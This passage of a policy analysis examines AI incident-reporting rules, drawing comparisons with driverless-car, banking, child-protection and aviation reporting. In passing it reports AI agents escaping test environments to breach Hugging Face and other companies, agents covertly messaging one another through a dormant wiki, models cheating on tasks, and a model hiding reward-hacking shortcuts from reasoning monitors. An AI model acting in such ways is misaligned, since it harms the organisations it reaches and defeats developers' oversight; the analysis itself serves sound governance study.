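The European Union's AI Act uses broader language. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which concerns high-risk systems.

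The specific deadlines come from a code of practice that OpenAI has signed. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the code allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying incomplete information. The Commission's reporting template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

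*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that, on 31 July, Commission officials said OpenAI had notified them about the Hugging Face incident before going public. They said the same of Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into three companies during tests. By OpenAI's own dates, the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice. The officials described these contacts as bilateral and had not yet decided whether to follow up "more formally", so OpenAI may have notified them out of prudence rather than under Article 55.

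OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the incident. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. The exemption might not cover the whole event, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI did not describe that model as unreleased.

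In a second case, a model misbehaved without doing measurable damage. For two months in the spring, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not reveal when the company had filed it. TNW points out that nobody had stolen anything and nobody could show harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing this kind of unintended behaviour.

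### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would replace the three state reporting regimes with a federal one covering any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

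Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control of a model. Companies would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control, but the bill would be stronger if it explicitly counted escaping from a test environment as one.

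| | California's SB 53 | EU Article 55 and code of practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an event without harm qualify? | Only deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Unclear, apart from cybersecurity breaches | Yes, under three of four triggers |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Minimum content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, internal use | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Date, reasons it qualifies, internal use |
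| Did it cover the Hugging Face breach? | No, according to state officials | Uncertain, because the main model was unreleased | Probably, had it been law |

The bill is weaker on what follows a report. It specifies only a few things a report must contain, leaves the rest to future regulation, and gives the new federal office no power to demand documents or compel testimony. If a company sent three lines about a break-in, the office could request more detail but not require it. The bill also omits the whistleblower protections in the discussion draft it descends from, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Employees could use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

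The bill had not become law by the autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In mid-November the governor of California was still attacking Washington for failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI.

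The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, but these do not fill the gap. Its August framework for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues list its commitments as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. None is a promise to tell the government or the public when something goes wrong. The auditors may well find incidents, but that depends on what the companies show them.

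### Narrow, broad and vague definitions

A narrow definition like California's keeps the number of reports down by excluding most warnings. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies only have to report mass casualties and enormous damage, the government learns only what it would have heard on the news anyway. A broad definition includes the warnings, but also many other events. If near misses are as common in AI as Wei and Heim report for other industries, requiring companies to report all of them could make the serious cases hard to find.

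Vague wording, by contrast, leaves companies to interpret the criteria. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they will do so differently, so that nobody can compare their reports. Vague wording also discourages reporting, because a company that reports every doubtful case will look more dangerous than a rival that resolves every doubt in its own favour. California asks companies to explain only why an incident qualifies, so the state never sees why a company decided that an incident did not qualify.

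The number of reports a broad definition would produce depends on whether companies must count actions, agents or events. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, but it was one breach with one set of causes. Requiring a report each time an agent stepped out of bounds would be unworkable, because METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, whereas one report per event would be manageable. If five companies each sent a short notice every week and an analyst spent half a day on each notice, the 260 notices would take 130 working days a year, less than one full-time job. This estimate would be too low if a heavy fine for omissions led companies to report everything, but it suggests that, because there are few frontier developers, an overwhelming number of reports is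 less likely than in a system open to millions of users.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum's best argument for keeping near misses in voluntary channels is that a reporting duty would discourage the sharing that already takes place. Companies exchange early warnings because they trust one another to use them for safety. If taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, they will "rationally limit what they share". The Forum also argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies have to report a cause they haven't yet worked out. Near-miss reports would be especially prone to this, since it often takes an investigation to learn how close a miss was.

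In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, the AI governance research organisation GovAI argues for mandatory reporting. It cites as evidence that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached, and the AI firms' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases, which the EU does not currently require. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source, and carry out plans to fix what failed. To encourage candour, GovAI proposes pilot safe harbours, which would protect companies from punishment for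 what they report in good faith.

Events in 2026 support GovAI's position on the main point. OpenAI already belonged to the Forum's voluntary sharing agreement, but whatever the members told one another in private, Hugging Face had to discover the break-in itself. After the breach became public, Anthropic reported its three break-ins on 30 July and another case in September, and by the end of September OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites. Companies evidently will disclose such events when public attention is high, but attention is a weak basis for a reporting system because it fades and some companies receive much less of it than others. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, which did not show that their competitors had none.

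The Forum has the better case on minor anomalies inside a laboratory. OpenAI's staff saw odd behaviour in May but did not recognise what it meant, and a legal duty to report would not have changed that. A duty might have led the company to assign someone to collect such observations, but it might also have made the company warier of writing them down. GovAI's requirement to preserve data addresses part of that risk.

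Arnold and Llerena suggest covering a wide range of events where the reporting burden is light and reserving more onerous disclosures for a narrower class. A company still containing an incident could send a simple notice at once and a full account afterwards. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies might anonymise and combine. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators revise the list of reportable events, because an event that is surprising today may no longer be informative once it is well understood. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a similar mixture in 2024, with mandatory reports for some incidents and voluntary and public reports for the rest.

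The dispute leaves a middle group of cases, in which an agent escapes its test environment but does no damage. Requiring companies to report these escapes is easier to defend than requiring them to report every near miss. An escape is a fairly definite event, the company can describe it before knowing the cause, and outsiders whose systems the agent reaches have an obvious interest in knowing about it.

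### California's plans to widen the duty

On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations to expand safety incident reporting, have the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A week earlier, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) had also concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat how to triage that information as a choice the state has yet to make.

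OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53, though they opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

The recommendations still need legislation, and their effect will depend on which part of the definition changes. Lowering the threshold from 50 casualties to five, or from $1 billion to $10 million, would not have made the July breach reportable, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was small. To cover a similar breach, the legislature would have to remove the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category, or stop requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk when a model deceives its developer.

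## Setting the penalty for silence

Widening the definition of an incident will achieve little if ignoring the duty to report costs a company little. A larger fine lowers the threshold at which a company will report. But a very large fine makes it sensible to report events that almost certainly don't matter, and any fine for hiding a known problem gives a company a reason not to find out about it.

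### Small fines and late reports in driverless cars

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or cars whose driver-assistance features steer and brake while a person supervises. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, the duty applies if the technology was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before a sufficiently serious crash. Penalties for a related series of violations can in principle exceed $100 million.

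The best-known violation was by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, due within a day, described the collision but left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging when the company met California's vehicle regulator the day after the crash.

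Cruise paid three penalties for what it had withheld. California's utilities commission imposed $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA settled for $1.5 million that September. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. If an honest report would have cost Cruise more than $2.1 million in lost business, these fines were too small to make honesty the less expensive choice, even if Cruise had been certain of getting caught.

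Cruise faced far heavier consequences outside the reporting rules. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had withheld footage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. But the risk of losing its permits and funding had not led Cruise to report honestly either. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find a deliberate plan to deceive. A penalty affects a decision only if someone thinks of it at the time, and nobody at Cruise could have looked up these consequences in advance.

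NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. From 16 June, companies had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some people had expected the government to repeal the order altogether, according to another law firm, Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

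In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had filed many of its reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. Late reporting is harder to punish than silence because the company did eventually report and can usually offer a technical excuse. But late reporting can do much of the same damage, because a regulator that learns of a defect months late cannot prevent the crashes that happen in the meantime.

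According to NHTSA, the deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash. This favours companies that learn little about their cars. Tesla's vehicles can send the company data after a crash, but many other manufacturers may hear of one only if a customer complains. In the first ten months of reporting, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. Because these figures also depend on how many cars each company had on the road, how often drivers used the feature, and how many crashes each company detected, they do not establish that Tesla's system was more dangerous.

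Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one detects 90 of them while the other detects 20. If both obey the law, the more observant company will look four and a half times as dangerous. NHTSA tells users of its data that they need to understand the data's limitations, but headlines and league tables rarely include them. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by publishing each company's count alongside a description of how the company finds out about crashes.

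### How higher fines can leave an authority knowing less

Banks have the opposite problem. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes, and it can face very large penalties if it doesn't. Financial institutions filed about 4.7 million of these reports in the 2024 financial year.

Nobody knows exactly how many bank reports are useful. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute has an interest in a low figure, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the share that is useful is probably higher. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020)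 that 72% of investigators at six federal agencies had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators could use the database while most of the reports in it go unread.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built a formal model of how fines can produce such a glut. In the model, a bank must spend money on screening to judge whether a transaction is criminal, and it can never be certain. Its report conveys little more than its suspicion. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but it pays nothing for a useless report. The authority uses the reports to choose whom to investigate, and it cannot investigate everyone.

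A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 30 involve laundering. For a cost of 500, the bank can screen them all and sort them into three groups:

- 20 look highly suspicious, and 10 of these are laundering (50%).
- 200 look mildly suspicious, and 10 of these are laundering (5%).
- 9,780 look ordinary, and 10 of these are laundering (0.1%).

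Each report costs the bank 1 to file. The authority can investigate 20 transactions and cannot tell which group a report came from. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that a missed case is discovered.

| Expected fine per missed case | Fee per report | The bank's cheapest choice | Reports | Cases caught in 20 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Screen nothing, report nothing | 0 | 0.06 |
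| 100 | 0 | Screen, report both suspicious groups | 220 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0 | Screen nothing, report everything | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 9 | Screen, report only the highly suspicious group | 20 | 10 |

With an expected fine of 10, ignoring the problem costs the bank 30 × 10 = 300, less than screening costs, so the bank does nothing. With an expected fine of 100, ignoring the problem would cost 3,000, while screening and reporting both suspicious groups costs 500 + 220 + (10 × 100) = 1,720, so the bank screens and reports. With an expected fine of 2,000, the fines for the ten cases that screening would miss become too expensive, and the cheapest policy is to report every transaction without screening. The authority then has a report on all 30 launderers but can find them no better than by picking transactions at random. This is the extreme case of Takáts's point that "more reports can mean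 less information".

A fee solves the problem by making a weak report cost something. When the expected fine is 100 and each report costs 10 in total, the bank gains by reporting only if the probability of laundering is above 10%. Screening and reporting only the highly suspicious group now costs 2,700, compared with 3,000 for doing nothing and 3,700 for reporting the mildly suspicious group as well. No fine alone would achieve this in this example, because the bank does not screen if the expected fine is below 36 and reports the mildly suspicious group too if it is above 36.

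Charging companies a fee to report incidents to the government makes sense only when fear of a fine has pushed their threshold for reporting too low. For many other reporters a fee would be perverse, because it would further discourage people who already have little reason to speak up, such as an engineer.

The model also depends on the assumption that a report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. If the bank could rank its 220 reports and the authority trusted the ranking, investigators would start with the strongest 20 and the others would do little harm. An AI regulator could therefore ask companies to state how serious each incident is and how certain they are of it, which is simpler than charging a fee. Companies would rank honestly only if they did not expect to be punished for every low ranking that later proved wrong.

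Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks need not ruin their reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data from the central bank and the anti-money-laundering authority to compare banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is weaker evidence against Takáts than it first appears, because inspectors, unlike a fine for a missed case, can take into account how well a bank screens its customers. The bank can therefore satisfy them by screening better as well as by filing more.

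### A million reports about AI training data

The CyberTipline, the US child-protection hotline run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), was also flooded with reports in 2025. Federal law requires online companies to report to it any apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about. Since 2024 the largest companies have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report and $1 million for later ones. The law sets no comparable fine for a mistaken report, so a company is in much the same position as Takáts's bank.

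According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, the hotline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million were connected to generative AI. About 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had scanned material from the public web before using it to train AI models. None of Amazon's reports contained information that anyone could act on. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

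The reports were also mostly wrong. Amazon says that human reviewers later classed 99.60% of its 1,098,047 reports as false positives and confirmed the other 4,376. The company retracted the false positives and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material. NCMEC could therefore act on at most 4,376 reports, up from zero, and only after Amazon had done a review that it could have done before filing.

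Meanwhile, the reports gave the public a distorted picture of AI. NCMEC recorded 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 figure would have been about 400,000, still a large rise. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how news organisations treated an earlier total of 485,000 as a count of AI-generated abuse images, although nearly 80% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no such images. For all of 2025, NCMEC counted just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made material, and 30,000 of users trying to make it from an uploaded file.

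It is uncertain whether the threat of a fine caused this. Amazon had also made a voluntary commitment to keep such material out of its training data, and it said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. Amazon Photos did better. Its human reviewers check each match before the company reports it, and the service reported 21,437 images in 2025. Checking the training-data matches would have been a much bigger job, but at 30 seconds each, five people could have done it in about a year.

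Amazon had little financial reason to do that work first, because filing an unchecked report cost it almost nothing. A fee of even $1 per report would have added up to $1.1 million, probably more than the reviewers' wages. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) points out that Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so NCMEC might find it awkward to impose such a fee. Amazon says it has improved its detection in 2026 and will include usable details where it has them.

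### OpenAI's police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI was following its own policy, not a reporting law, when it decided not to contact the police about a user in British Columbia. It banned the user's account in June 2025. About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police, but managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. In a lawsuit described in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, British Columbia makes the allegation, not yet tested in court, that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused.

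Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had consulted mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts and made its criteria for a credible and imminent risk more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

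O'Leary dated the consultation to "several months ago", so the change apparently began before the shooting. If it did, OpenAI could have used the new criteria to re-examine accounts banned under the old ones. A lower threshold helps with old cases only if someone reviews them again, and O'Leary does not mention any such review. The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released the user's name.

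OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how many of the referrals resulted from the looser criteria, or what share were false alarms.

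Even a small number of referrals can seriously harm the people referred. OpenAI cites as a success a case in Brazil, where prosecutors accuse a farmer of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life or put a man in jail who would never have acted.

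Privacy suffers as well, since finding 200 people to refer means scanning everyone else's conversations and having staff read the ones that software flags. Al-Sibai describes the hostile reaction to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that it might contact the police in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. One objection was that a hoaxer could send the police to someone's home by typing threats in that person's name. People who need help with violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and that only a small subset is investigated further. This should reduce these harms but not remove them.

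The courts may now decide how heavily AI companies are penalized for staying silent. Victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company has asked the judge to dismiss the families' claims and keep the chat records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026). If courts award large damages for missed warnings and little for mistaken ones, AI companies will have the same reason as banks to report defensively, which will harm the people they report.

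OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing detailed referral figures. The most useful would be the number of referrals, the share police acted on, and the share police judged mistaken. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether the new threshold is too low.

### The incentive not to look

When announcing the province's lawsuit, British Columbia's attorney general stressed that the conversation had been alarming enough to trigger a review by OpenAI's employees. That is a fair point about what the company knew, but a company that never scanned its users' conversations would have had no review to cite. It might still face a negligence claim, but the claim would be harder to prove.

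The same difficulty arises whenever a duty covers only known problems. The law on child abuse material requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to search. NHTSA's deadline starts when a manufacturer hears of a crash, and California's 15-day deadline for AI developers starts when they discover an incident. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed that punishing companies for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring employees, because monitoring also produces evidence against the company.

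A heavier penalty for concealment can make this worse. Suppose an AI developer can search for a serious flaw at a cost of 1 and has a 10% chance of finding one. Fixing the flaw early saves 30 in later damage, and admitting to it costs 25 in lawsuits and bad publicity. If the expected penalty for hiding a known flaw is only 5, the developer does best to search, fix any flaw and say nothing, for an expected gain of 0.1 × (30 − 5) − 1 = 1.5. If the regulator raises the expected penalty to 100, a developer that finds a flaw will report it. But searching now has an expected value of 0.1 × (30 − 25) − 1 = −0.5, so the developer does not search, which means it still reports nothing and no longer fixes the flaw.

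Something similar can happen inside an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty had worked.

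The comparison with companies is limited because a company can foresee a lawsuit and decide not to investigate, whereas training reinforces whatever output avoids the penalty. The practical lesson is still similar, because a penalty on disclosure also damages the evidence developers need to detect misbehaviour. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

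### Search duties, lower fines for self-reports, and bonds

The most direct remedy is to require companies to look for incidents. Banks already have to monitor transactions as well as report suspicious ones, and US authorities punish them if they don't. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to violations of anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. They did not have to prove that the bank had recognised and hidden each criminal transfer.

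A search duty for AI developers could require them to keep logs of what their agents do, run monitoring software on those logs, employ enough people to read the alerts, and let inspectors check all three. In the example above, any expected penalty above 0.5 for failing to search would make searching worthwhile again. Defining an adequate search is difficult. If the rules are too specific, companies will run the prescribed monitor and ignore newer problems it cannot detect.

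Such a duty suits a developer's own agents and tests better than users' private conversations. Requiring companies to scan conversations would extend surveillance to everyone who uses the product. In the United States, it could also undermine prosecutions, because a court might treat a company that the government forces to search as an arm of the government and exclude the evidence it found without a warrant.

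Lower fines for prompt self-reports make it less expensive for a company to admit a problem. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), showed that a government can offer such a discount without weakening deterrence. If the fine for a concealed violation is $1 million, the maximum under California's AI law, and the chance of detection is 20%, a company that stays silent expects to pay $200,000. A fine of slightly less than $200,000 for companies that report themselves makes reporting cheaper than silence, and a company considering a violation still expects to pay almost as much as before.

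This calculation assumes that the company already knows about the violation. The discount has to be larger to encourage it to look for violations. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and meets certain other conditions, can avoid 75% of the punitive part of the fine, or all of it if the company found the violation through a systematic audit. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules.

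A discount cannot remove lawsuits or bad publicity. The developer in the example will search only if admitting a flaw costs it less than 20, so if lawsuits and publicity alone cost more than that, it will not search even when the fine is zero. The discount should also depend on completeness. Cruise's first report was prompt but omitted the most important fact, and a rule that rewarded speed alone would have rewarded it. A company that does not yet know the cause of an incident could still qualify by saying so and filing an update later.

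A refundable bond would make the penalty for concealment easier to collect. A developer would deposit money before training or releasing a powerful model and get it back after a fixed period, unless an audit or outside evidence revealed that it had hidden an incident. US law has used a similar arrangement for surface coal mining since 1977. Mining companies post a bond before they dig and recover it once they have restored the land, so the money is available even if they go bankrupt.

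The bond has to be large enough that a developer would expect to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. If an honest report would cost a developer $50 million and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, the bond must exceed $250 million. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that sum would cost an honest developer $12.5 million a year, or less if the deposit earned interest. The largest AI companies could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to, so the regulator would have to adjust the bond to the risk of the model.

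The developer should forfeit the bond only for concealing an incident. If it lost the money whenever an incident occurred, the bond would give it another reason to hide incidents. Compliance is also harder to verify for AI than for mining, because an inspector can see whether a company has replanted a hillside but cannot see an incident that nobody recorded. Without a duty to keep logs and search them, the companies that looked least for incidents would be the most certain to get their money back.

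## Offering immunity and confidentiality, as aviation does

Even a heavily discounted fine leaves a company worse off for admitting a violation that nobody else would have discovered. In American aviation, by contrast, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and promptly reports it to NASA can avoid punishment entirely, and NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing any information. Designers of AI reporting systems often want to copy this arrangement, but it relies on features of aviation that AI companies mostly lack.

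### What a pilot gets for reporting to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

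The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, pilots have a reason not to report their own mistakes to it. The FAA concluded that more people would report if NASA received the reports and kept the names secret, and the two agencies signed an agreement that August. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

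The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms, which give reporters confidentiality and, separately, relief from punishment. The FAA does not ask NASA for reports, NASA does not hand them over, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using them in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

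The relief from punishment matters when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for instance from a controller. It may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident, and no FAA action showing that the pilot lacks the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
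- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

The reporter's proof of filing is a strip on the form with their name and contact details. NASA's analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp it with the time, send it back and keep no copy, so the reporter has the only evidence of who filed. The reporter needs to produce the strip only if the FAA brings a case. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

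Immunity can give pilots a financial reason to report their mistakes. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, the FAA has a 5% chance of noticing, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $500. Confessing to the FAA without immunity would make the $10,000 loss certain. Reporting to NASA takes perhaps $50 worth of the pilot's time and removes the $500 risk, so filing is worthwhile even for a pilot who doesn't care whether anyone learns from the mistake. But if the FAA had no chance of noticing, the immunity would be worth nothing, and only pilots who wanted to help others would file.

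Many people do file reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists about 400 reports a month early on and 106,087 in 2023. By 2025 the average had reached 11,000 a month, according to the aviation news site AIN (2025), and NASA has now received more than 2.3 million reports.

### When the report is the only evidence

Because NASA does not keep reporters' names, it cannot send a careless pilot for retraining. Airlines can do so through a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee of a manager, an FAA inspector and usually a union representative. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee can prescribe a remedy such as training or counselling. If the committee accepts a report and the employee completes the remedy, the FAA takes no action against them.

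The rules are most lenient when the report is the only evidence of an event. The committee may then accept it however late it arrives. If the FAA has other evidence, such as a complaint to a hotline, the committee can consider the report's lateness. Even if the committee accepts the report, the FAA may use that other evidence to investigate.

The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional violations. If a rejected report appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence. After most other rejections, the FAA learns only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to gather its own evidence. This reassures employees who are unsure whether a mistake counts as reckless, because if they guess wrong, their report does not supply the evidence for a prosecution.

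One pilot's report can also prompt others in the crew to report. If it implicates a colleague who has not filed, the committee may invite the colleague to file, and refers the case to the FAA if they do not. Each pilot therefore has a reason to report once they suspect the other will.

*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, describes how this immunity can go too far. In January 2006, a mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak in an engine that two pilots were running. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours and the committee accepted it, although the authorities would have investigated a death anyway. The FAA's member of the committee had flown for the same airline. The pilots received letters of warning. The auditors found that some committees treated ASAP as an "amnesty program" and thought any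 corrective action was inappropriate.

Many pilots thought the programme was too harsh and saw extra simulator sessions or test flights as punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways left the programme after disputes over the treatment of people who had reported, and Delta's pilots stayed out for two years. The FAA has since defined reckless conduct as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety", which should reduce the arguments. The FAA's list of exclusions still does not mention accidents.

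### Do people file only for insurance?

Some pilots see the NASA form as a "get out of jail free" card, according to the aviation lawyers at Shackelford. NASA encourages liberal filing with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" and does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, about one for every 246 reports. That ratio is consistent with a large number of routine reports, but it does not measure the share of reports that are useful, since several reports can support one alert and reports that prompt no alert still go into research and training.

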